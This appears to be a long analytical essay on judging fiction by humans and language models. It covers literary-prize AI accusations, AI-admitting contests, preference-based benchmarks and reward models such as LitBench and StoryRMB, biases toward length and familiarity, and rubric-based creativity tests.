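Organisers could help judges assess originality, without revealing whether a person wrote the text, by telling them when each story was written and which earlier works it draws on. Identifying those works would be difficult for a language model's story, because the model has learned from a vast number of books, but organisers could at least name any author whose work was used for fine-tuning. Blind judging with this information seems the best way to assess the story itself. A prize that honours a writer's achievement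 also has to establish who wrote the story.

### Two prize-winners under suspicion

In May 2026, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the literary magazine *Granta* published. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes a post by Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies innovation and AI, that said the story looked entirely AI-generated. Others made the same accusation. Sigrid Rausing, *Granta*'s publisher, said that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that the truth might never come out, according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*. In a later statement that Scroll.in published, the magazine acknowledged that the authors had strongly rejected the accusations.

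The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, spent a month reviewing the winning stories. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), said that it had questioned all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their notes and time-stamped drafts. The Foundation did not use AI detection tools, and was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, as Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* reports, but *Granta* stopped publishing the winners.

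The jury and the accusers disagreed about the prose as well as its origin. The prize citation that Mollick quoted praised the story's "lyrical precision" and the restraint of its voice. In *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, Ilo describes critics who called the story AI-generated and a terrible read, full of tedious metaphors. Ilo objects that the supposed giveaways are also ordinary literary devices. Some critics may have suspected a machine because they already disliked the metaphors. Hearing the accusation may also have led others to dislike them, as the label experiments would predict. Separating these possibilities would require giving the story to readers who had never heard of the dispute and mentioning the accusation to only half of them.

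Clearing Nazir did not show that the jury had chosen well. Farook said he was confident in the winning stories' merit, but drafts and interviews are evidence about authorship. McLennan (2026), in *AJ Chronicles*, complained that the Foundation cared more about how the work was made than about which writing was best, though he allowed that this might be important. The criticism is a little unfair, because the Foundation was answering an accusation about authorship, but McLennan is right that authorship and quality are separate matters. At least seven people had read each winning story before the accusations began. If the review had found that a machine wrote one of them, that alone would not have shown that those readers were wrong about its sentences.

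The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October over its winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. According to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026), *The Atlantic* reported that a detection tool had marked all of the story as AI-generated except for lines from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied the allegation, saying the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil.

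The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed his drafts. The statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page lists four draft documents and up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI, and in November the prize confirmed his award.

Mutsaka adds that some people on social media asked whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. Two cases can't show how common such bias is, which would require comparing how often people accuse different groups of writers whose stories are similar. But such bias could distort judgements of quality as well as being unfair. Chu and his colleague found that the AI label lowers ratings of human-written stories, so a false accusation probably makes a writer's work seem worse. If people suspect writers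 from some countries more readily, readers will underrate those writers for reasons that have nothing to do with their fiction.

From 2027, the Caine Prize will require declarations about AI use and give its judges guidance on assessing and raising concerns. The guidance might help judges avoid careless accusations, but it could also make them suspicious while they are still deciding how good a story is. Judges could avoid this by scoring every story before they discuss who or what wrote it.

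### Contests that admit AI

In 2023, the organiser of a contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu invited Shen Yang to enter a science fiction story and hid from the judges that AI had produced it, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*. Shen had used 66 rounds of prompting to generate the prose, title, illustrations and pen name. The story won second prize, but it shared that prize with 17 others, and 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something. The result shows that a machine-written story could do respectably with judges who didn't know its origin, but it doesn't show that the story could beat the best human work.

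By 2026, the association behind that experiment had helped set up a separate section for AI-assisted fiction. 紫牛新闻's *五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了，它们是这样被评选出来的* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives the scoring scheme. Judges award up to 25 points for imagination, 20 for scientific rigour, 20 for literary expression, 25 for suitability to the theme and 10 for proper use of AI, which entrants have to document. The scheme scores how entrants used AI separately, so anyone who thinks it irrelevant can ignore those 10 points. However, the judges know that every entrant used AI, which may affect how they award the other 90 points.

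Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, a science fiction prize run by the newspaper Nikkei, has accepted AI entries since it began in 2013. Nikkei's rules for the thirteenth award require a non-human entrant to have a human guardian or representative, and keep entrants' personal details from the judges. But hiding a writer's name may not hide the use of AI, so the award is not clear evidence about blind judging.

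Nikkei's February announcement of the Hoshi Shinichi Award winners, *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, up from 93 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI.

Those three winners had used AI very differently. In "Genome Tower", which won the grand prize, AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease, according to Yu. Another winner, En Shijima, said that working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. The third, Rino Takinouchi, started with material from ChatGPT, then repaired its broken logic and dated phrases, added scientific detail and wrote a new ending. Even a judge who thinks that process matters would have little reason to mark all three stories down by the same amount. The experiments by Sears and Weisberg and by Abel and Johnson don't show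 how readers would respond to such cases, because they described each story as the work of either a person or ChatGPT.

The organisers announced in November on the award's news page, Nikkei's *トピックス* (2026), that the current round would be the last. They said the award had fulfilled its original role to some extent, and did not blame AI for the decision.

A contest could measure how much a story's origin matters to its judges by asking them to score each story twice, first blind and then after learning how the author produced it. A judge who lowers her score for originality because the story copies an earlier one can point to what was copied, but if she lowers her score for pacing, she would have to explain what the new information revealed about the pacing.

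A story's origin matters less in tests that compare two language models, because neither story has a human author whose achievement might count in its favour. Readers who dislike machine-written fiction also have no obvious reason to mark down one story more than the other.

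## What goes wrong when reader preference becomes a benchmark or a training signal?

Developers who compare two language models have to turn thousands of separate reader votes into a score. They can use the score as a benchmark, to rank models by how well they write or automated judges by how well they predict readers' votes. They can also use it as a training signal, which changes what the models write. A flaw in the votes does more damage in training, because the model then produces more of whatever won.

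### From choices to a score

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each story, or each language model, a score s. The chance that a reader picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The gap between A's and B's scores is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the recorded choices, then sorts them into a leaderboard. Because gaps add up, the scores also predict results for pairs nobody has compared. If A leads B by 0.32 and B leads C by 0.50, then A leads C by 0.82 and should win about 69% of the time.

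A leaderboard covers only what people have voted on. To score new stories, developers train a reward model, which reads a text and outputs a score r. For each pair in the training data, they minimise

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

with r in place of s in the formula above. The loss shrinks as the score of the chosen text rises above the score of the rejected one. In preference training, developers then adjust a language model so that its own stories score higher.

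Suppose 80% of voters read for plot and pick story A over story B 70% of the time. The other 20% read for style and pick A only 10% of the time. A's share of the vote is

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58

so A wins 58% of votes and leads by ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. If the two groups are the same size, A's share is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.40, and A trails by 0.41. Neither the stories nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. A wins only if plot readers make up more than two-thirds of the voters.

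More votes don't solve this. With ten thousand votes from the first crowd, A's share would be within about one percentage point of 58%, but the ranking would still depend on who was in the crowd. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on the stylistic habits of language models, says that people who rate model outputs come disproportionately from technical and educated populations and tend to reward clearly structured prose. It offers this as background and doesn't test it. If so, a taste suited to instructions and reports may also be shaping fiction.

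### Two benchmarks for stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote them. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as better. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and a separate training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories.

Raw upvotes are messy, so Fein and colleagues filtered them. They dropped stories that had fewer than ten upvotes or were very short or very long. They kept a pair only if the winner had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so that a head start couldn't explain the win. Finally, they removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story about as often as the longer one.

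Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, built a benchmark called StoryRMB. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt, one chosen story and three rejected ones, and a judge has to find the chosen story. The verdicts come from three procedures:

- In 394 items, four language models broadly agreed on how to rank four machine-written stories. Annotators, who were English students with bachelor's degrees, then checked the ranking. If they couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood.
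- In 230 items, the four models disagreed strongly, so annotators ranked the stories themselves.
- In 509 items, one story came from a person on r/WritingPrompts. Xia and colleagues presumed that it was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm this. They started with 600 such items and dropped 91 in which the annotators were unsure.

| | LitBench | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|
| Task | pick the better of two | pick the best of four |
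| Writers | people | language models, plus one person in 509 items |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Best existing judge | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 66.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Best model trained for the task | 78% | 75.0% |

A score of 78% on LitBench means a model can usually tell which of two posts got more upvotes on one forum. In some of the instructions they tried, Fein and colleagues directly asked the model judges which story would get more upvotes from the Reddit community.

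The evidence that this skill extends to other readers is weak. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and ranked them with their best reward model. They then showed the model's first and last choices to 46 crowd workers, who picked the first choice 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues count this as validation, but the gap in quality between the best and worst of 64 stories should be about the largest in the batch, and readers only slightly favoured the model's first choice. On five outside sets of writing comparisons, the model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the others. Fein and colleagues explain that those sets compare edited drafts, largely machine-written, whereas LitBench compares whole stories by people. That explanation is fair, but developers who train on a reward model will mostly be scoring machine-written text.

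A StoryRMB score is harder to interpret because it mixes the three procedures. A program that could recognise the human story and nothing else would get all 509 human items right and a quarter of the rest by guessing, scoring about 59%. That is higher than the score of every existing reward model that Xia and colleagues tested, and higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.8%.

The human items also assume that the human-written story is better, which is what the experiments with readers were trying to test. General readers have often preferred machine-written stories, yet Xia and colleagues report no item in which the annotators rejected that assumption. If the annotators knew which story was human-written, as the description suggests, this may have raised their opinion of it, as it did for readers in the label experiments.

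Xia and colleagues have better evidence that their reward model, StoryReward, predicts what their annotators like. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and annotators ranked them. When StoryReward and an older reward model each picked a story, annotators had ranked StoryReward's pick higher in roughly 70% of cases and lower in about 20%. In the rest, both models picked the same story.

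### Length, visibility and obvious errors

Before Fein and colleagues balanced their story pairs for length, the longer story won in 65% of them, so a rule that always picked the longer story would have been right 65% of the time. A reward model trained on the unbalanced pairs usually gave the longer story the higher score. Using such a model as a training signal would teach a language model to pad its stories.

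Balancing for length can remove real differences in quality, because some long stories may win by developing their characters more fully. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, acknowledge the general problem that a model trained after removing the effects of length, topic or genre predicts what people choose when those things are equal, rather than what they choose on the forum.

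The other distortion is visibility, because a story posted early, or when many people are online, can collect votes that have little to do with its text. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much such signals matter on r/WritingPrompts. They measured accuracy as the chance that their model scores a randomly chosen successful story above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy started at 0.79 and fell by about 0.05, or a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing, as they corrected for up to 70 features they judged irrelevant to quality, such as the time of posting. The rest of the advantage may reflect the writing, but the correction can't cover influences nobody recorded, such as a popular author's following.

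Fein and colleagues admit that upvotes also reflect humour, social dynamics and reputation. To defend using upvotes, they trained a simple model on 32 features of the texts. It correctly predicted 61% of held-out pairs, and the features that mattered most were literary, such as a protagonist's reflections on her own feelings. They conclude that the votes capture aspects of writing quality as well as popularity. But the model saw only the texts, so it could not have found an effect of posting time or reputation. Readers can also upvote introspective stories because they enjoy introspection.

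*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, tried to remove the easy cues. Trained annotators scored machine-written texts on a four-point scale from "elementary" to "creative". The team filtered out texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length, which left 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The team infers that current preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors.

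That inference is plausible, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Two of the four reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. Correcting it probably wouldn't change the average much, since raising one of those English results by 20 points would raise the average by only 2.5. More seriously, the lengths of the winning English texts varied about three times as much as those of the losing ones, so length may still have been a clue to which text won.

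The best model in *Beyond Correctness* writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and it reached 81.8% accuracy in English. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that judging creative writing may require such reasoning. In LitBench, however, reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%, and a standard reward model did as well as any other judge once Fein and colleagues had trained it on stories. The results may differ because the annotators in *Beyond Correctness* applied a written scale, which a model can reason through, while people on Reddit just clicked. If so, the best way to build a judge depends on whose preferences it has to predict.

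### A small bias towards the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate texts systematically favour familiar ones. They call this typicality bias and report finding it in existing preference data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which discusses their work, raters tend to favour responses to which an untuned language model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct.

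A better reward model wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias is in the choices that the reward model correctly learns to predict. Training can also magnify it. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model ends a story with a reconciliation 60% of the time and with a quarrel 40% of the time, and that readers think the two endings equally good. Raters still give a small bonus to the more familiar one, equal to α × log(old probability). Putting the bonus into the formula gives

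new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α is four times β, the odds of a reconciliation rise from 1.5:1 to 1.5⁵:1, or about 7.6:1. The model now reconciles its characters 88% of the time, even though no reader thought that ending was better.

Prose isn't better just because it's unfamiliar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that making a model's word choices more random has only a weak effect on how novel people find the text and a stronger effect on how incoherent it is. Raters who favour familiar prose will therefore sometimes be right. But a bonus for familiarity also applies when the unfamiliar version is just as good.

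### Short excerpts and quick verdicts

Reading is slow, so researchers who want many votes use short texts. The stories in LitBench average 550 words. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) showed readers random 150-word snippets, and acknowledges that this leaves out anything that exists only in longer texts, such as a plot arc.

Readers can judge from a random snippet whether a writer handles a sentence well, but not whether a dull conversation in chapter two turns out to matter in chapter nine. Judging by snippets also favours prose with an immediate effect. A striking simile in every paragraph may win at 150 words and become exhausting over 300 pages. If developers train a model on readers' votes on snippets, it learns to write good snippets and isn't penalised if they don't add up to a good book.

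Short forms also have their own conventions. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. One winner, written for a prompt that allowed at most 50 words, describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that she is in the shower. The joke is good, but skill at this kind of story is weak evidence of the ability to write a novel.

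Paid readers may also choose without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists several ways this happens. People under time pressure rely on superficial features. When each text has different strengths, they judge by whichever feature stands out. If they are unsure but have to answer, the answer may not reflect any preference. Chung and colleagues removed two participants who had spent less than ten seconds on each pair, too little time to read 300 words, and let the others answer "unsure". StoryRMB handled doubt less well in the items that models had already ranked, because when an annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood as if people had endorsed it.

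### Does preference training produce kitsch?

Klinge and colleagues, whose readers mostly enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more than human ones, argue that kitsch is an almost necessary result of how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This favours common phrases, and probably also common emotions, because broad grief appears in more texts than any particular complicated grief. Preference training, which they call "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal", then teaches the model to write what people like. The resulting fiction is competent, conventional and emotionally obvious, which matches Tomas Kulka's account of kitsch. Klinge and colleagues also say that a model has no artistic intention and so nothing of its own to communicate, and they find it hard to imagine training that would fix the problem.

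Only one part of this argument concerns reader preference. If its claims about prediction and intention are right, models would produce kitsch even without training on readers' votes. The part about preference is also too quick to equate mass appeal with kitsch, since Dickens had mass appeal and so do many well-made thrillers. Whether training on votes produces kitsch depends on what the voters reward.

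Popular taste, as measured by Reddit votes, doesn't favour every sentimental device. In Fein and colleagues' simple model, warm depictions of close families helped a story to win, which fits Klinge and colleagues' argument. But irony and dark humour also helped, and an abrupt shift from despair to hope counted against a story. GPT-4o's story about the grieving father ends with that kind of shift, when he suddenly resolves to change, so training on these votes might discourage one of the habits that made the story kitschy. The effects are small, though, and the simple model is only modestly accurate.

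Evidence that preference training narrows what models write is stronger, although much of it doesn't come from fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved the variety of a model's answers, while training on preferred and rejected pairs reduced it. After preference training, all the model's answers to a question meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. Repeating an answer is a problem in fiction, but it may be correct on TruthfulQA, which asks factual questions.

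*Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that further training after a model has learned to predict text makes its writing more predictable, but barely increases how much it favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This further training usually includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of votes. Predictable prose also isn't necessarily sentimental. Instruction manuals, for example, are predictable but not sentimental.

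Some stock material simply comes from stories in the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later training data of a single open model. A developer who wanted to make the cliché less common could start by removing those stories, whether or not readers like it.

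The best evidence that a preference-trained model's prose need not be conventional comes from the fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. GPT-4o had already been through preference training, and the researchers blame its post-training for the safe, polite prose it wrote when they only prompted it. After they fine-tuned it on the complete works of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, its vocabulary became ribald and somewhat profane, and expert readers praised its idiosyncratic voice. The blandness was therefore a default that further training could change. Klinge and colleagues could reply that the model borrowed the voice from Tulathimutte, and that kitsch also borrows other artists' innovations. But that objection is about originality, and by making it they would give up the claim that the prose must be conventional.

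No experiment described here compares stories by the same model before and after preference training. Researchers could give both versions the same premises and ask readers which story relies more on stock emotions and which is better, without telling them which version wrote each story. They could also train two copies of the model, one on votes from general readers and one on votes from expert readers. If both copies became equally sentimental, the cause would be preference training itself, and if only the copy trained on general readers' votes did, the cause would be the choice of voters.

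### One reader at a time

Another reply is that developers shouldn't average tastes. Suppose a third of readers love story X, a third love Y and a third love Z, and everyone ranks a fourth story, C, second. C beats X with two-thirds of the vote, because only X's admirers vote against it, and it beats Y and Z in the same way. C therefore tops the leaderboard without being anyone's favourite, and a model trained on these votes would learn to write C for everyone. A model personalised to each reader could instead give them the story they love.

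Researchers disagree about whether individual taste is worth measuring. Spangher and colleagues divide a preference into parts that a program can check, parts that people can put into words, and a part that people share but can't put into words. They label the rest "noise & personal preference". Chung and colleagues try to predict part of that remainder. They suspect that training on averaged preferences is one reason machine-written texts are so alike.

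Chung and colleagues hired 60 readers, and each chose one snippet from each of 100 pairs. The snippets included old novels, modern fiction, poems and Reddit stories, and some were written by Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4.1. Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement was low (average kappa 0.14). The researchers then trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until they had tested every choice. These personal models were right 75.8% of the time, while a model trained on the majority verdicts of all the readers predicted new majority verdicts 67.7% of the time.

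The method inflates the personal models' score, so their win is less clear than it looks. Chung and colleagues tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. With only ten test pairs, luck matters a great deal. If ten programs guessed at random on every pair, the best would score about 74% on average. The ten versions of a model resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller. The personal models also improved with more training data, which suggests that they learned something. But logistic regression, a simpler method tested without selecting the best round, predicted individual choices only about 62% of the time. Selecting the best round also raised the score of the model of majority verdicts, but much less, because each of its test sets had about 200 pairs.

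The two percentages also measure different things, one a single reader's choices and the other those of majorities. Researchers would need to test how well the pooled model predicts each individual's choices to find out whether personal models are worth having. They should also show readers some pairs twice, because no model can be expected to predict a reader's choices much better than her own earlier choices do.

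What people say they like is a poor substitute for what they choose. Chung and colleagues' participants filled in a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued. The best model based on such answers correctly predicted the choices of readers it had not seen before 63% of the time. Someone may sincerely say in a survey that they value "original style" and still choose the plainer of two snippets.

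Other personalised datasets rely on even less direct evidence. *StoryLens* (2026) builds profiles from the Goodreads reviews of 780 readers, covering plot, characters, language, worldview and theme, and ranks rewritten chapters by how well they match each profile. A high rank shows that a chapter fits the reader's profile, but the reader might still dislike it. *PREFINE* (2025) generates stories for particular users, but one of its two datasets includes only one earlier choice per user. A single choice between two plots can't show whether the user loves surprise endings or dislikes the other plot's hero.

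One compromise is to report results separately for groups of readers, such as the two clusters that Marco and colleagues found. In the earlier example, a benchmark would report that story A wins 70% of votes among plot readers and 10% among style readers. Recruiting more readers from one group would make that group's figure more precise without changing the other's, and a publisher could weight the two figures to match its expected audience. Such figures can validly predict how similar readers will choose between similar texts, but only if the groups are large enough. When Chung and colleagues sorted their 60 readers into ten clusters by taste, one cluster contained a single person, who was exceptionally fond of dialogue.

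### What happens to a common standard?

The main objection to personal scores is that they don't measure which story is better. If one reader's model favours a greeting-card verse and another's favours Milton, both models can predict their reader's taste accurately, and neither score indicates that the readers disagree about anything. A reader who thinks a story is "good but not for me" can't record that they think it is good. A prize jury or a teacher choosing a syllabus still has to make one decision for many people.

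A subjectivist would accept this without regret, because subjectivists don't believe there was a common standard to lose. A follower of Hume can accept part of it, because a personal model suits blameless differences in taste, such as those that come with age. But the model treats differences that come from careless reading the same way.

A personal score is also based on a reader's past preferences, and readers often come to love books that they would have rejected a few years earlier. A model trained on the choices of Hume's twenty-year-old will keep recommending Ovid, and if developers use its scores to train a language model, that model will keep writing him similar work. Personalised training could therefore reproduce the problem of easy appeal within each reader's own taste, even if it made stories more varied across the population.

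Reporting preferences by reader group still gives a partial ranking that all the groups share. If every group prefers story A to story B, A ranks higher regardless of how many voters were recruited from each group. If the groups disagree, the benchmark can show the split without naming a winner.

When different groups of readers agree, they still agree only about what they like. Chung and colleagues' 60 readers had very different tastes, but only six chose human texts more often than machine-written ones. A critic who thinks the human texts were better could say that nearly all these readers share a weakness for easy prose.

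## Do rubrics, originality measures or argued criticism do better?

If nearly all the readers in a poll share a bias toward easy prose, no way of counting their votes will reveal it. Researchers and critics have therefore tried methods that don't start from readers' preferences. Some score each story on a rubric, and others use a program to measure how far a story differs from existing writing or from other stories. The oldest method is criticism that gives reasons, which anyone who doubts the verdict can check against the text.

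### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking measure a person's creativity with tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. Scorers consider fluency (how many ideas the person has), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality and elaboration (how much detail). In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted these four criteria to finished stories. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 measures, which the researchers condensed into 14 questions. A judge answers each question yes or no and gives a reason, and the story's score is the number of yeses.

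Ten other experts, including writing teachers, literary agents and writers with MFAs, applied the test to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-4 summarised each of these in one sentence, and three models each wrote a story of similar length from the summary. Three experts judged each story without knowing who or what had written it. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for four of the questions and for the whole test.

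| Question | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ending feel earned? | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 0.48 |
| Are the turns surprising and appropriate? | 88.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 0.39 |
| Is the writing original and free of clichés? | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| Is there a subtext as well as a surface meaning? | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
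| All fourteen | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed better on total scores, which correlated at 0.69 between judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues say this agreement confirms the validity of the test, but agreement only shows reliability, and even that is less impressive than it looks. The *New Yorker* stories passed nearly everything and GPT-3.5's passed almost nothing. Suppose the judges could tell only which source a story came from, and each said yes at random at that source's pass rate. If p is the pass rate for one source and P is the overall pass rate, they would still reach

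kappa = 1 − [average of p(1 − p) over the four sources] / [P(1 − P)]

For the question about subtext, this gives 0.65, and the experts reached 0.66. Averaged over all fourteen questions, it gives about 0.40, and the experts reached 0.41. They scored higher on a few questions, notably whether a reader would get an original idea from the story (0.66 against 0.43), and lower on others. So the experts clearly agreed that professional stories were better than machine stories from 2023. The figures don't show that they could agree on which of two good stories was better, which is the comparison developers now need.

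Personal taste influences the choice of questions in this test. One asks whether the parts of a story form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", which a judge can hardly answer without considering whether she enjoyed it. Another rewards sophisticated metaphor, idiom or allusion, which a writer of bare prose may avoid on purpose. The eight people who proposed the measures also refined them while reading a sample story from *The New Yorker*, the magazine that supplied all the human stories in the experiment. A panel of romance editors might have written different questions, perhaps about whether the reader wants the lovers to end up together.

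### Patricio Pron against GPT-4

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest between the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4. The contest's rubric was based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. A group of experts turned this definition into scores from 0 to 3. They merged novelty and surprise into "originality" and translated value as "attractiveness", which a text has if it engages the reader and is satisfying to read. Judges rated the attractiveness of the style partly by whether they enjoyed reading the text. The rubric therefore includes personal taste by design, as half of its definition of creativity.

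Pron and GPT-4 each supplied 30 film titles, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for all 60. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English. In Pron's highest-rated synopsis, Walt Disney's heirs thaw him out, and he leaves puddles around his mansion while he plans a new theme park. In GPT-4's highest-rated synopsis, a girl in a windswept town in Maine finds an antique key under her grandmother's floorboards and sets out with her brothers to learn why their mother vanished.

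Six critics and scholars gave Pron an average of 1.94 for creativity, roughly double GPT-4's score. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, while GPT-4 averaged 0.36 in Spanish and 0.63 in English. GPT-4 received the top creativity score eleven times, each for a different text. It also wrote better under Pron's titles than under its own, scoring 57% higher for originality of style. Pron disliked GPT-4's titles and said he "tried to take them in completely different directions".

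The rubric told judges to score originality whether or not they found the text attractive, but their scores for originality and attractiveness correlated at 0.78, more closely than either did with the separate score for creativity (0.73 and 0.72). Marco and colleagues take the correlations with creativity as support for Boden's definition. The judges may instead have given high marks on every criterion to texts they liked. Or they may have judged originality and attractiveness separately, and the scores correlated only because Pron beat GPT-4 on both. Calculating the correlations separately for each writer's texts would help to distinguish these explanations. The contest wasn't fully blind, because three of the six judges read all of GPT-4's texts in English and all of Pron's in Spanish.

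Both studies used models that are now several generations old and compared them with very strong human writers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), which collected ratings on eleven qualities, including the four Torrance headings, no longer found the gap. People gave 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and 100 stories by five more recent models 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. Machine stories scored significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. But Reddit users are easier to match than Pron, so we can't tell from this result how much of the change comes from better models.

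### Scoring longer stories

Later benchmarks extend rubrics to longer fiction. For *Towards A "Novel" Benchmark* (2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues collected 500 stories, half in English and half in Chinese. None is as long as a novel, and the English ones run from 3,000 to 12,000 words. Eight arts faculty members or students with long experience of literary reading scored each story from 1 to 5 on ten measures. Three measures cover the whole story (narrative complexity, creativity and emotional resonance), three cover its elements (plot, character and setting), three cover its sentences (grammar, fluency and variety of language), and the tenth is overall quality.

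The judges also highlighted well and badly written passages and recorded specific faults and merits in plot, character and setting, such as an abandoned subplot, a character who changes beliefs without explanation or a twist that is unexpected but plausible. A second reader can check whether a subplot was abandoned far more easily than whether the plot deserves a score of 3.

Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.735 in English and 0.754 in Chinese. Alpha resembles kappa but can take account of how far apart two scores are. As in the Torrance-based test, large differences between sources probably helped:

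| Average score, English stories | Prize-winning | Ordinary web fiction | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 4.16 | 4.19 | 2.94 |
| Emotional resonance | 4.63 | 3.89 | 2.91 |
| Fluency | 4.57 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Overall quality | 4.60 | 4.08 | 2.91 |

Comparing the first two columns is a modest test of validity, because the judges didn't know which stories had won prizes. They ranked the winners higher overall, as the prize juries presumably would have, but not for creativity. In Chinese, they ranked the winners higher for both. The comparison with GPT-4o is less fair because the human stories were all realist fiction, while the model's covered seven genres.

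The benchmark did reveal a fault that wouldn't show in short excerpts. In the machine-written stories, the passages that judges admired fell mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, and the later chapters repeated earlier material. Human stories stayed good throughout. GPT-4o couldn't write more than about 2,000 words at once, so the researchers had it plan each story and then write it in chapters. This can't fully explain the decline, because stories by a second model, LongWriter, also got worse even though it wrote each one in one go.

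Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *WebNovelBench*, replaced the human judges with a language model and the absolute score with a rank. They collected 4,000 Chinese web novels with more than 10,000 readers each. A model extracted the main characters, plot points and scenes from ten chapters of each novel. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the original chapters from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including rhetorical devices, sensory detail, distinctive dialogue and coherence between scenes. A statistical procedure then weighted the eight scores, but the weights range only from 0.115 to 0.138, so the result is close to a plain average.

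To test a model, the researchers give it the extracted material for chapters from 100 of the novels and have it write them afresh. DeepSeek-V3 scores the results, and each gets a percentile:

percentile = share of the 4,000 novels with the same score or a lower one

Each model's rank is the average of these percentiles. GPT-4o reached 69.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.0% and Qwen3-235B 99.9%. Nine of the 24 models scored above 98%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best ones.

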